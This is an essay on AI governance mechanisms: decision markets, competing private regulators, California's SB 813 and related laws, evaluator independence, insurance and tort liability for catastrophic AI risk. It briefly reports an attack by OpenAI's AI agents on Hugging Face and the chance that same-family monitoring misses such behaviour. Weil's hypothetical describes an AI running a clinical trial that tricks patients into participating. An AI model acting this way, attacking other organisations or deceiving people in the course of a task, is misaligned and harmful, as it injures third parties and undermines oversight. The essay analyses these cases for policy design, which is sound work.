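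Regulators face a similar situation, because evidence about a model can arrive at any time and they may have to act at once. Hanson would hold a separate market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. The regulator might ask traders every week whether to release a model, reject it or wait another week. Traders would have no reason to bet on what they might learn before the decision, since they could bet on waiting instead. But a six-month delay would take about 26 rounds of trading, and each round would need enough traders to set a meaningful price.

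### Traders who want their bets to count

Cancelled trades also give people a reason to misreport their beliefs. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm (2010) studied a decision maker who always picks the option with the best forecast. They showed that no standard rule for scoring forecasts makes honesty the best strategy for every trader.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, illustrate the problem with the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two programmers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she only raises A's price to 70%, the manager still hires B and the exchange cancels her trade. She does better by also pushing B's price below 70%, so that the manager hires A.

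With Hanson's market maker and b set to $10,000, the expert expects to make $216 from correcting A's price. Her trades against B cost her nothing, because the exchange cancels them once the manager hires A. The manager ends up with a programmer whose chance of finishing on time is 10 percentage points lower than B's. This works only if the expert trades last, since a later trader could profit by restoring B's price. Similarly, a trader who had spotted a mistake in the release market might exaggerate the danger of delay so that the regulator would release the model and the trade would count.

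Chen and colleagues remove this incentive by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the expert's payment by that chance:

payment = s / d

Here s is the ordinary score for improving the forecast, and d is the probability that the decision maker chooses the option. Suppose the manager hires the leading candidate 95% of the time and the other candidate 5% of the time. If A is behind, the expert has a 5% chance of being paid 20 times the usual amount for correcting A's forecast. She still expects $216, the same as if A were ahead, so she gains nothing by changing who gets the job.

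They also prove that honest forecasting requires every option to have some chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about an option that the decision maker will never choose. No outcome could show which of them was right, so both expect the same payment for the same forecast, and no payment rule can get both to report honestly. Dynomight uses a similar argument to prove that changing the payouts can't fix a market that cancels all trades below a certain price.

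The remedy assumes that the expert cares only about the average payment from the market and treats each forecast separately. Chen and colleagues leave out anyone with another stake in the decision. A developer that expects to make $2 billion from a release would still have a strong reason to distort the forecasts, even if the market paid well for honest ones.

Chen, with Ruberry and Shnayder, also studied a simpler method, in which the decision maker asks a single expert to recommend an action. They point out that the expert's incentives then have to match the decision maker's. A bonus for a good outcome could achieve this without any random choice, but the decision would rest on one person's knowledge.

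### The cost of deciding at random

Giving every option a chance means the regulator must sometimes do what it believes is wrong. Suppose everyone knows that a model did badly in its test, and the market correctly favours delay. If the regulator releases it anyway, the risk of an incident rises from 15% to 30%, which adds $75 billion in expected harm if an incident costs $500 billion. The table shows what a random release would cost on average, and how much the market's sponsor could lose if b is $10,000 and prices open at 50 cents.

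| Chance of releasing the model anyway | Average cost of the extra risk | Payment multiplier if that happens | Most that the sponsor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.75 billion | 20 | $139,000 |
| 1% | $750 million | 100 | $693,000 |
| 0.1% | $75 million | 1,000 | $6.9 million |

Making a random release rarer reduces the danger, but the amount the sponsor might have to pay grows without limit as the chance of release approaches zero. The regulator must also be willing to carry out the release. A minister would probably stop a lottery from releasing a dangerous model, and if traders expected that, they would lose their incentive to be honest.

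Hanson has suggested making only a small share of decisions at random. A decision maker could roll two dice and, only if both land on one (a 1 in 36 chance), flip a coin to choose the policy. Markets whose trades counted only after a double one would show the correct prices of 8.5 and 17 cents. More recently, he has suggested randomly rejecting about 5% of the policy changes that would otherwise go ahead, since failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one.

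A commenter on Hanson's post asks whether the trades would have to depend on the lottery, and in the delay example they would. If the regulator randomly released 5% of the models it had meant to delay, the ordinary release price would rise only from 4 cents to 5.2 cents, still far below the 15 cents for delay. A separate market in those random releases would trade at 30 cents, twice the delay price, which would show that delay halves the risk after a bad test.

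For an AI regulator, delaying a safe model is a less harmful mistake than releasing a dangerous one. The regulator could delay a few models at random after good test results, and traders could then compare the 2% risk with delay to the 4% risk without it. But this would not show how much delay helps after bad results, which matters more. To learn that, the regulator would have to release some models that had failed the test.

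### Buying and selling the forecasts

Under Chen and colleagues' payment rule, an expert whose forecast turns out badly may owe money, and the multiplier increases the debt. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to create the same average incentives with contracts that people buy in advance. If the regulator has a 5% chance of choosing an option, a contract on it pays $20 instead of $1 when that option is chosen and an incident follows. When the incident risk is 30%, the contract is worth 0.05 × 0.30 × $20, or 30 cents.

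Buyers can't lose more than they paid, so nobody has to collect debts from them. But they get no refund if the regulator chooses a different option from the one they bet on. Someone who buys only contracts on an option with a 5% chance of being chosen will lose the whole stake at least 95% of the time, and few people would accept that for a small expected profit.

The sponsor also takes on more risk, because traders can buy any number of contracts on the option the regulator chooses, so the sponsor can't know its largest possible loss in advance. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take over part of this risk. If traders spend $1 million on an option with a 5% chance, an insurer could collect the $1 million and pay $20 million if the regulator chooses that option. The odds of the draw are known exactly, so this risk would be much easier to insure than an AI accident. Wang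 and Pfeiffer prove their results mathematically and don't test the design on real traders.

### What online organisations have tried

Most practical trials of futarchy have taken place in decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which operate largely through software and usually give members one vote for each digital token they hold. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, reports that very few members vote in most DAOs. In 17 of a sample of 21, fewer than ten people or delegates controlled a majority of the votes. Commercial DAOs also have a ready-made measure of success, since their members may simply want the token price to rise. The DAO Gnosis was already using some principles of futarchy in 2020, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Prediction Worth Testing*.

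MetaDAO, which runs on the Solana blockchain, uses real-money markets to make binding decisions. Traders buy and sell the token in two markets. Trades in the first count only if a proposal passes, and trades in the second only if it fails. If the average price over several days is sufficiently higher in the first, the software carries out the proposal. In 2025 MetaDAO began helping new projects raise money under the same rule. One of them, the investment fund mtnCapital, raised several million dollars, and later that year a proposal to close the fund and return the money passed under this rule. Traders could judge that proposal fairly easily by comparing the token's price with its share of the cash, but they would have no such benchmark for the effect of delaying an AI model.

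In March 2025, the Optimism Collective, which governs a group of linked blockchains, ran a trial in which a market chose five projects to each receive 100,000 of the collective's tokens, worth roughly $400,000 in total. Traders used play money to forecast how much each project's deposits would grow over 84 days if it received a grant, and a council made its own choices for comparison. The forecasts were far too high. A market can overestimate every project and still rank them correctly, but five grants are too few to show whether this one chose better than the council.

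Manifold's users also tried futarchy in a best-of-seven match of rock paper scissors against a user called Tumbles. In each round they traded on which move would give them the best chance of winning the match, played the move with the highest price and cancelled the trades on the other two. Tumbles chose his move before trading opened and could trade during the early part of each round. The market won 4–3. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* doubts that this is a meaningful test. Random play would have had an even chance of winning.

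These trials mostly involved willing participants and small stakes, whereas AI policy would attract people determined to exploit the rules. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how someone could write a proposal that raises the token's price in the market where it passes without creating equivalent value for holders. It concludes that DAOs can't yet run this kind of futarchy securely without human reviewers. An AI regulator would likewise need officials to decide which proposals reached the market, and those officials would hold much of the power that futarchy is meant to give traders.

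### Who defines success?

A regulator has no token price to maximise. If its market measured only incidents, delay would always score better in the example above, because delay reduces the risk after either test result. The regulator would then delay the release indefinitely. The measure therefore has to include the benefits of a release.

Suppose a six-month delay costs users and the developer $500 million and reduces the risk of an incident from 17% to 8.5%. If the regulator values the harm from an incident at $10 billion, the delay prevents $850 million of expected harm and is worthwhile. At $1 billion, the delay prevents only $85 million of expected harm and is not worthwhile. The decision would depend on the regulator's valuation even if traders estimated both risks perfectly. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts for this kind of reason that values and beliefs can be separated as neatly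 as futarchy requires.

Hanson would leave the definition of welfare to elected representatives, who could start with GDP and add measures of health, happiness, leisure, inequality and the environment. He would have independent agencies measure welfare, with enough overlap between them to deter corruption. He would also let courts strike down some changes to the definition. Even so, lobbyists who now argue about policies would have good reason to argue about the definition instead, because a small change in the value it assigns to an incident could decide many releases at once.

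The measure may also stop reflecting what people care about once decisions depend on it. Suppose the market is based on incidents that developers report, and someone proposes letting developers settle claims in secret. The true incident risk stays at 17%, but the share of models with a reported incident falls to 6%. Traders would correctly predict the fall, and the market would rank secret settlements above a delay that halved the true risk. More accurate traders would make this choice more certain. Independent inspectors could look for unreported incidents, but the decision would then depend on how many they found.

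Waiting longer to measure a policy's effects would capture more of them but make trading less attractive. Suppose a five-year contract costs 50 cents, and a trader thinks it has an 80% chance of paying $1 if the trade stands. If there is an even chance that the exchange will cancel the trade at the end and refund her 50 cents, she would get back 65 cents on average. That is a return of about 5.4% a year, which is hardly worth the risk if a savings account pays 4%.

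Whatever date is chosen for measuring welfare, traders who care only about their winnings would ignore the risk of extinction, because nobody could collect if everyone died. Suppose a policy would make everyone 1% better off but carry a 2% chance of killing them all. Expected welfare would fall by about 1%, yet these traders would price the policy as a 1% gain.

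## Should private regulators compete to oversee AI?

Futarchy would let politicians choose the goals and traders choose the policies. A regulatory market divides the work similarly, but licensed private regulators take the place of traders. Hadfield and Clark first circulated the idea in 2019 and give a detailed account of it in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark works for Anthropic, one of the developers that such regulators would oversee.

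### How the market would work

The government first decides what outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. The government then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Every company covered by the law must hire one of these regulators, pay its fees and accept its rules, inspections and fines, but can switch to another. The government checks the results, and it can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that misses the required outcomes.

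Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because every licence requires the same outcomes. In Hadfield and Clark's example, the government would set a date by which frontier developers must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find out what harm it could do. A panel of experts would license only companies whose tests justify high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make biological weapons. The panel would rely on its own judgement at first and could add numerical targets later. A Chinese standard for generative AI already sets some, requiring a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

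Hadfield and Clark think that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to decide questions such as what counts as discrimination. They point out that an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires businesses to set objectives such as fairness but leaves the technical detail to them.

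### What competition is supposed to add

Competition gives private regulators a reason to invent better tests. Suppose it costs $5 million to test a model properly, and a private regulator finds a way to do it equally well for $2 million. It can charge $4 million, undercut its rivals and still make a $2 million profit. A government department that made the same discovery would earn nothing from it. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of such profits to attract investors, who can fund several methods at once, and engineers who now work for AI companies. They cite a 2024 estimate that only 2% of AI research concerned safety.

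Government supervision might also become easier. Officials could watch five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies, and each regulator would have a reason to expose rivals that cheated. A private regulator could hold licences in several countries. A facial recognition company could then pass one regulator's tests and sell its software in every country that accepts them, while each country kept its own targets.

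Frontier AI is a poor fit for this model because it has so few developers. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies could not sustain a competitive market of regulators. Even five might not be enough. If a private regulator needs two clients to cover its costs, five developers can support only two regulators, one with two clients and one with three. The smaller regulator would go out of business if it lost either client, so it would have a strong incentive to avoid offending them.

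### Joining in return for legal protection

Dean Ball's 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary form of private regulation. A developer that joins must meet a higher standard of care, and a private body authorised by the government checks that it does. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's models cannot sue the developer for compensation under tort law. Developers that don't join remain under existing law.

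Ball would have the private body oversee the whole company, because developers update their models almost weekly and a rule written for one model soon goes out of date. The private bodies could also pass safety information between competitors, who might breach antitrust law by sharing it directly.

A developer that expects to pay $100 million a year in damages for misuse will join the scheme if certification costs $30 million. It will stay out if it expects to pay only $10 million because courts rarely hold developers liable. The scheme therefore attracts developers only where liability law is already fairly strong. Once a developer has joined, it also loses a financial reason to prevent misuse beyond what the private body demands. Victims would have to sue the person who misused the model, and that person may have no money.

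### Shopping for the laxest regulator

In both versions the developer chooses who will judge it, and will prefer someone lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing the licence to prevent this. Suppose a private regulator could win two more clients by relaxing its tests, each worth $6 million a year in profit. Its licence is worth $50 million in future profits. If the government has a 10% chance of catching it within the year, the regulator would gain $12 million against an expected loss of $5 million. The government would need at least a 24% chance of catching it to make cheating unprofitable.

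More competition can weaken the threat of losing a licence. If new rivals drive down fees until the licence is worth only $20 million, the government needs a 60% chance of catching the regulator. Limits on market share, which Hadfield and Clark suggest to preserve competition, would also help, because a regulator that could not take on more clients would gain less by being lax.

Cheating is harder to detect when disasters are rare. A government can compare private regulators by counting the car accidents their clients cause. Suppose, though, that a strict regulator's clients have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 2% chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 98% chance of a clean record, and the lax one still has an 82% chance. The government would have to judge them on test results instead, which would require much of the expertise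 it had hoped to get from them. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still have to recruit technical experts.

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when the government doesn't check private regulators' work. Companies that issue bonds pay these agencies to grade the bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers could approach several and hire the most generous. The American commission that investigated the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. Hadfield and Clark blame the failure on the lack of formal government oversight and on rules that protected the agencies from liability for mistakes.

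Competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) studied corporate bond ratings as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. The two older agencies' ratings rose and became less accurate at predicting which companies would default. These agencies competed without effective oversight, so the finding doesn't refute Hadfield and Clark's proposal, but it does show that the proposal depends heavily on oversight.

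### Which payments keep a regulator vigilant?

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government should pay private regulators. Each regulator chooses whether to spend 1 unit of profit on good tests, which catch an unsafe company 60% of the time. A regulator that doesn't spend it catches no unsafe companies. Companies see the regulator's choice before they decide whether to develop AI safely. Over time, regulators and companies copy whichever strategies earn the most.

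Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying private regulators. A "bounty" rewards a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any that miss an unsafe company.

| What companies do | Bounty: good tests | Bounty: no tests | Vigilant payment: good tests | Vigilant payment: no tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
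| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only if the regulator has good tests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why bounties fail. A regulator earns no bounty whether or not it invests, because its clients behave if it does, and it catches none of those who cut corners if it doesn't. A larger bounty would not help, since a regulator that deters every client never collects it. In the simulations, regulators stop investing and companies act as if the market did not exist. Bova and colleagues also warn that a regulator paid by bounty might exaggerate or invent violations.

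Under the vigilant payment, a regulator keeps the money if it deters its clients from cutting corners and loses it if it neglects its tests. Many regulators in the simulations therefore invest, but not all do. One reason, shown in the first row of the table, is that once companies have become safe out of habit, a regulator can save money by dropping its tests and still collect the full 1.2 units. Companies then learn that they can cut corners again.

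The vigilant payment works only if the government discovers what the private regulator missed. If it discovers only half of these cases, a regulator without tests keeps 0.6 units on average, compared with 0.2 for one that invests in them, so regulators stop investing. The government could restore the incentive by raising the payment above 2 units. If it discovers only one case in ten, the payment has to exceed 10 units, ten times what the tests cost. Hadfield and Clark give the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to supervise the company properly before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

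Bova and colleagues find that regulatory markets balance safety and innovation better than a government regulator that always invests in good tests. The government regulator deters more unsafe behaviour, but it slows companies down even when the risk is low enough that society would prefer them to move fast. Private regulators give up in many of those cases because they can't deter the companies and so lose their payment. But Bova and colleagues find that overregulation matters little when the harm to outsiders is large. Their model therefore gives much less reason to prefer private regulators to a public one for catastrophic risks.

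Companies in the model also cannot shop for a lax regulator; they respond to the one they are matched with. Bova and colleagues do expect that companies would pay more for favourable evaluations, which is one reason they assume that careful regulators earn less.

### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a way to stop such shopping in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the environmental regulator. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

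The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of the plants, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but when the engineers checked, they found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so selecting more honest people does not fully explain the improvement.

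The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the fall. This is the best evidence that changing auditors' incentives can change what the audited companies do. But the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

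An AI regulator could copy much of this design. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would choose the evaluator and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Repeating a test is harder for AI than for smoke, because two competent teams might disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Developers would also object to giving unfamiliar evaluators access to their secrets.

Random assignment removes the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on, but the regulator could make evaluators compete in another way, by giving more assignments to those whose results were confirmed when others repeated the tests. Evaluators would then compete to satisfy the regulator instead of the developer, although the regulator would have to control their costs itself.

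### From SB 813's first draft to the law

California came close to adopting Ball's version in SB 813, a bill sponsored by Fathom, where Ball was a fellow. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill began in February 2025 as a measure about occupational therapists' records. In March its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". The state's Attorney General would have designated these private bodies for three years at a time, and they would have certified AI models whose developers took enough care to prevent injury and damage.

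Certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the developer acted intentionally. By May 2025 an amendment had weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could overturn with evidence. A committee held the bill back that month. When McNerney revived it in January 2026, the presumption was gone and the private bodies had become "independent verification organizations", or IVOs.

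Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a voluntary framework, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the requirements for becoming an IVO and work out how to suspend or remove one. The law sets no deadline for the agency to designate the first IVO.

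Companies, partnerships, nonprofits, universities and individuals that audit AI for others can all apply to become independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The company being assessed may still pay the IVO at "reasonable market rates", but the law forbids terms that make the payment depend on the result.

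That rule prevents a developer from paying only for a favourable report, but the developer can still hire someone else next year. Suppose an IVO charges $2 million a year and expects to keep a satisfied client for five years. A harsh report in the first year could cost it $8 million in future fees, even though its fee for that year doesn't depend on the result. The Gujarat experiment removed this pressure by taking the choice of auditor away from the plant.

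A favourable finding helps a developer much less than it would have under the 2025 bill. If someone sues the developer for harm, the fact that an auditor followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law also states that California does not endorse any AI model. Developers might still pay for a voluntary assessment to reassure customers or insurers.

The final law also weakened the link between an IVO's status and the results it achieves. Under the 2025 bill, the Attorney General could have revoked a private body's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The final law requires the agency to consider failures such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity, but does not list harm from an approved model. IVOs must send the agency and the Legislature annual summaries of their standards and methods, whereas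 the 2025 bill would have required the private bodies to report the combined results of their assessments.

### A licence without a duty, and a duty without a licence

AB 1405, the companion law that creates California's compulsory register of AI auditors, is meant to fill a gap that business groups had pointed out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813* (2026), quotes their letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405. The groups wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. The state can use the register to identify auditors, but the register doesn't create demand for their work.

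Illinois has created demand for AI auditors. SB 315 requires developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs. The audit must describe any significant departures from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. State officials can read the full report, and the developer must publish a summary.

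The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following the safety framework it wrote for itself. A developer could pass the audit by carefully following a weak framework. In a regulatory market, the government would set a safety target, and the private regulator would have to show that the developer's models met it.

| Scheme | Must developers buy oversight? | Who approves the private overseer? | What does the overseer check? |
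|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market | Yes | Government, through a licence | Whether companies meet outcomes set by the government |
| California's SB 813, as signed | No | Government Operations Agency | Risks, using methods that the IVO proposes |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, above the revenue threshold | The developer chooses an auditor, who must follow accepted auditing standards | Compliance with the law, and internal controls |
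| Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill | Yes, twice a year | A federal centre, through a licence | Compliance with the law, and whether the developer's safeguards are adequate |

The federal draft, which two members of Congress released in June 2026, comes closest to a regulatory market. Developers would have to hire a licensed IVO, and the federal centre could revoke the IVO's licence. But the draft does not tie the licence to a measurable safety outcome, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request.

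State schemes could also conflict. Ohio has considered its own IVO bill and Connecticut a pilot programme. TechNet, a trade association that opposed SB 813, warned that developers might face conflicting best practices. Hadfield and Clark would expect private regulators to reduce this problem by obtaining licences in several states, but that works only if each state accepts methods developed for another.

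### Who pays for independence?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, faced the problem of independence in the summer of 2026, when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 of credits for running OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

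The free credits meant that OpenAI supplied one of the main inputs to an investigation of itself, though they don't show that METR went easy on it. Suppose an evaluator can afford $50,000 of credits itself and an investigation needs $400,000. A developer could shrink the next investigation to an eighth of that size by declining to help, without ever asking for a favourable report. An evaluator that wanted to keep working would have some reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

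If an investigator uses a model from the same family as the developer's, it might overlook the same behaviour that the developer's own monitoring missed, because models in one family may share blind spots. The investigator could have people check a sample of the results, or repeat part of the analysis with a competitor's model, but either would add to the cost.

SB 813 doesn't clearly solve this problem. Its payment rule would prevent OpenAI from making the credits conditional on the findings. It also requires the agency to consider whether an IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement. But SB 813 doesn't oblige developers to provide credits or access to their models. Illinois gives auditors a right to the material they need, although the developer still chooses who receives it.

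A common fund would reduce dependence on any one developer. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the fund could buy $400,000 of credits for each of 125 investigations. Anthropic's policy framework, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, supports government or pooled funding so that evaluators remain financially independent. The law would also have to require developers to sell access on ordinary terms, since they could otherwise refuse even if the fund could pay.

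Private regulators would still have personal ties to the AI companies they assess. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and Hadfield and Clark want more engineers to leave AI companies and start private regulators. Former lab employees understand the models best, but some will be judging former colleagues or hoping to return to a better-paid job at a lab. Barring them from assessing a recent employer would reduce these conflicts of interest, but it would also leave fewer qualified people to do the work, particularly while most of the expertise is in a handful of companies.

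## Can insurance and catastrophe bonds put a price on AI risk?

An insurer depends on developers for business, just as a private regulator does, but it also has to pay when one of them causes harm. It therefore has a reason to inspect its clients and charge the dangerous ones more. But developers will buy insurance only if the law makes them pay for the harm they cause.

### What compulsory cover adds to liability

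Suppose a lab with $100 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A safety measure that costs $1 billion and halves that chance would save society $5 billion in expectation. But the lab can lose only its $100 billion, so the measure would save the lab only $0.5 billion, and the lab won't buy it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to avoid a larger one.

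If the lab had to insure the full $1 trillion, an insurer that charged only the expected loss would set the premium at $10 billion. The safety measure would lower the premium to $5 billion, so the lab would gain as much from it as society does. The law would have to make cover compulsory, because no lab would voluntarily pay $10 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion.

The premium also has to fall when the lab becomes safer. Suppose the lab has a 1% chance of a smaller accident that would cost $50 billion, which it could afford. Halving that chance would save the lab $250 million in expected losses if it were uninsured, but nothing if it had a policy that covered the whole loss at a flat price. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else pays for the losses.

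*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes combining compulsory insurance with strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless. Developers alone would be liable for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, and an insurance premium would give them an outsider's estimate of it. Compulsory cover would also stop the safest developers from opting out and leaving insurers with only the riskiest clients.

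Trout would cap liability well above what a developer could pay on its own, because unlimited cover would be unaffordable. He doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers more careful. If he is wrong, the cap would leave developers much less careful than a higher one would. Under a $200 billion cap, the measure in the example would save the lab $1 billion, a fifth of what it would save society.

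### Making near misses expensive

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that reveals a larger danger, the court would add punitive damages for the larger danger. In Weil's example, a system running a clinical trial tricks patients into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer was lucky that the system revealed the problem by causing harm that a court could still compensate.

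The punitive damages for one victim, as set out in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, would be

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

Here N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, C_P is the victim's ordinary damages, and C_T is the total compensable harm the system is expected to cause. E_P measures how closely the catastrophic risk is tied to the kind of injury the victim suffered. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

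Suppose a court values human extinction at $80 quadrillion, or $10 million for each of 8 billion people, and the system had a one in a million chance of causing it. N is then $80 billion. A patient whose injury was of average relevance and made up 1% of the compensable harm would receive $800 million on top of ordinary damages.

A lab with $100 billion could just about pay the full $80 billion. If the chance of extinction were one in 100,000, the lab would owe $800 billion and go bankrupt, so punitive damages, like ordinary ones, are limited by what the lab can pay. Insurance might not help, because some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers pay punitive damages.

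The damages also have to make up for cases in which no warning comes. If only one dangerous system in ten causes a compensable harm first, the developer of that one must pay ten times N for developers' expected payment to equal N. Weil's formula produces this increase if C_T is the harm expected in advance. But he suggests estimating C_T from the harm the system actually did, and developers would then expect to pay only a tenth of N.

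Juries would need help estimating N. Weil suggests that evaluators estimate, for each route to catastrophe, whether the system was capable of taking it and how likely it was to do so. The sum of these estimates would be a minimum, since evaluators may miss some routes. The jury would have to judge the risk as it looked when the developer trained or released the system, without counting the accident itself as evidence.

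Trout objects that such damages might violate the constitutional right to due process, that courts' estimates would vary widely, and that developers might consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that companies might eliminate the warning incidents without reducing the catastrophic risk much. He would therefore give E_P a lot of weight. On the Institute for Law & AI website, he also accepts that liability works poorly for dangers that are unlikely to produce any warning.

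In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects three other scholars' view that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. According to Harvard College (2026), by February 2026 his framework also included insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States already requires nuclear plant owners to carry accident insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped each operator's liability to encourage private investment, and owners now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more than that, the whole industry contributes, up to a maximum that the Congressional Research Service (2025) put at $158 million for each of 95 reactors. Together, the insurance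 and industry contributions would provide about $15.5 billion, and a 5% surcharge could raise the total to about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any further damage.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a similar structure for AI, with the government covering losses above the private layers. In return, the government could demand better security, more transparency or contributions from developers. The paper credits Price-Anderson with giving insurers the confidence to enter the market and notes that the system has earned the government a modest net profit.

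No accident has yet tested the upper layers. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in liability claims and legal costs, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*. The first layer, then $140 million, covered all of it.

An AI pool would also have far fewer members than the nuclear pool. Five developers paying $158 million each would raise $790 million, and each would have to pledge about $3 billion to match the nuclear total. A catastrophe might destroy confidence in the AI industry, so the developers could be short of money when payment was due.

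A low cap can weaken incentives compared with ordinary liability. The table uses the lab from the earlier example and assumes insurers charge exactly the expected loss.

| What the lab or its insurer must pay after a $1 trillion accident | Expected cost at a 1% chance | Expected cost at a 0.5% chance | What the safety measure saves the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own $100 billion, without insurance | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
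| $15.5 billion, the nuclear total | $155 million | $78 million | $78 million |
| $200 billion, about the level Trout mentions | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| The full $1 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

If liability were capped at the nuclear industry's level, the lab would have less reason to be careful than it would without a cap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that the government's conditions would partly offset this, but those conditions would then serve the same purpose as ordinary regulation.

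### Charging for risks that nobody can insure

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory state insurance scheme for AI risks that are otherwise uninsurable. Developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on the expected harm. Trout says this fee can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax. It could account for risks far larger than the government could pay for, because it influences developers before any harm occurs.

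An official would struggle to set the fee, since developers know more about their models. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn a bonus if their answer proves more common than predicted. If 30% of experts choose an answer when the prediction was 20%, each expert who chose it scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, so each expects to score best by answering honestly.

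Developers have another reason to lie, because a high estimate raises their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee and ensuring that most respondents are independent experts. But a developer could then gain by exaggerating the risk from its competitors. Trout wants heavy fines for collusion, but these would not stop a developer from exaggerating on its own.

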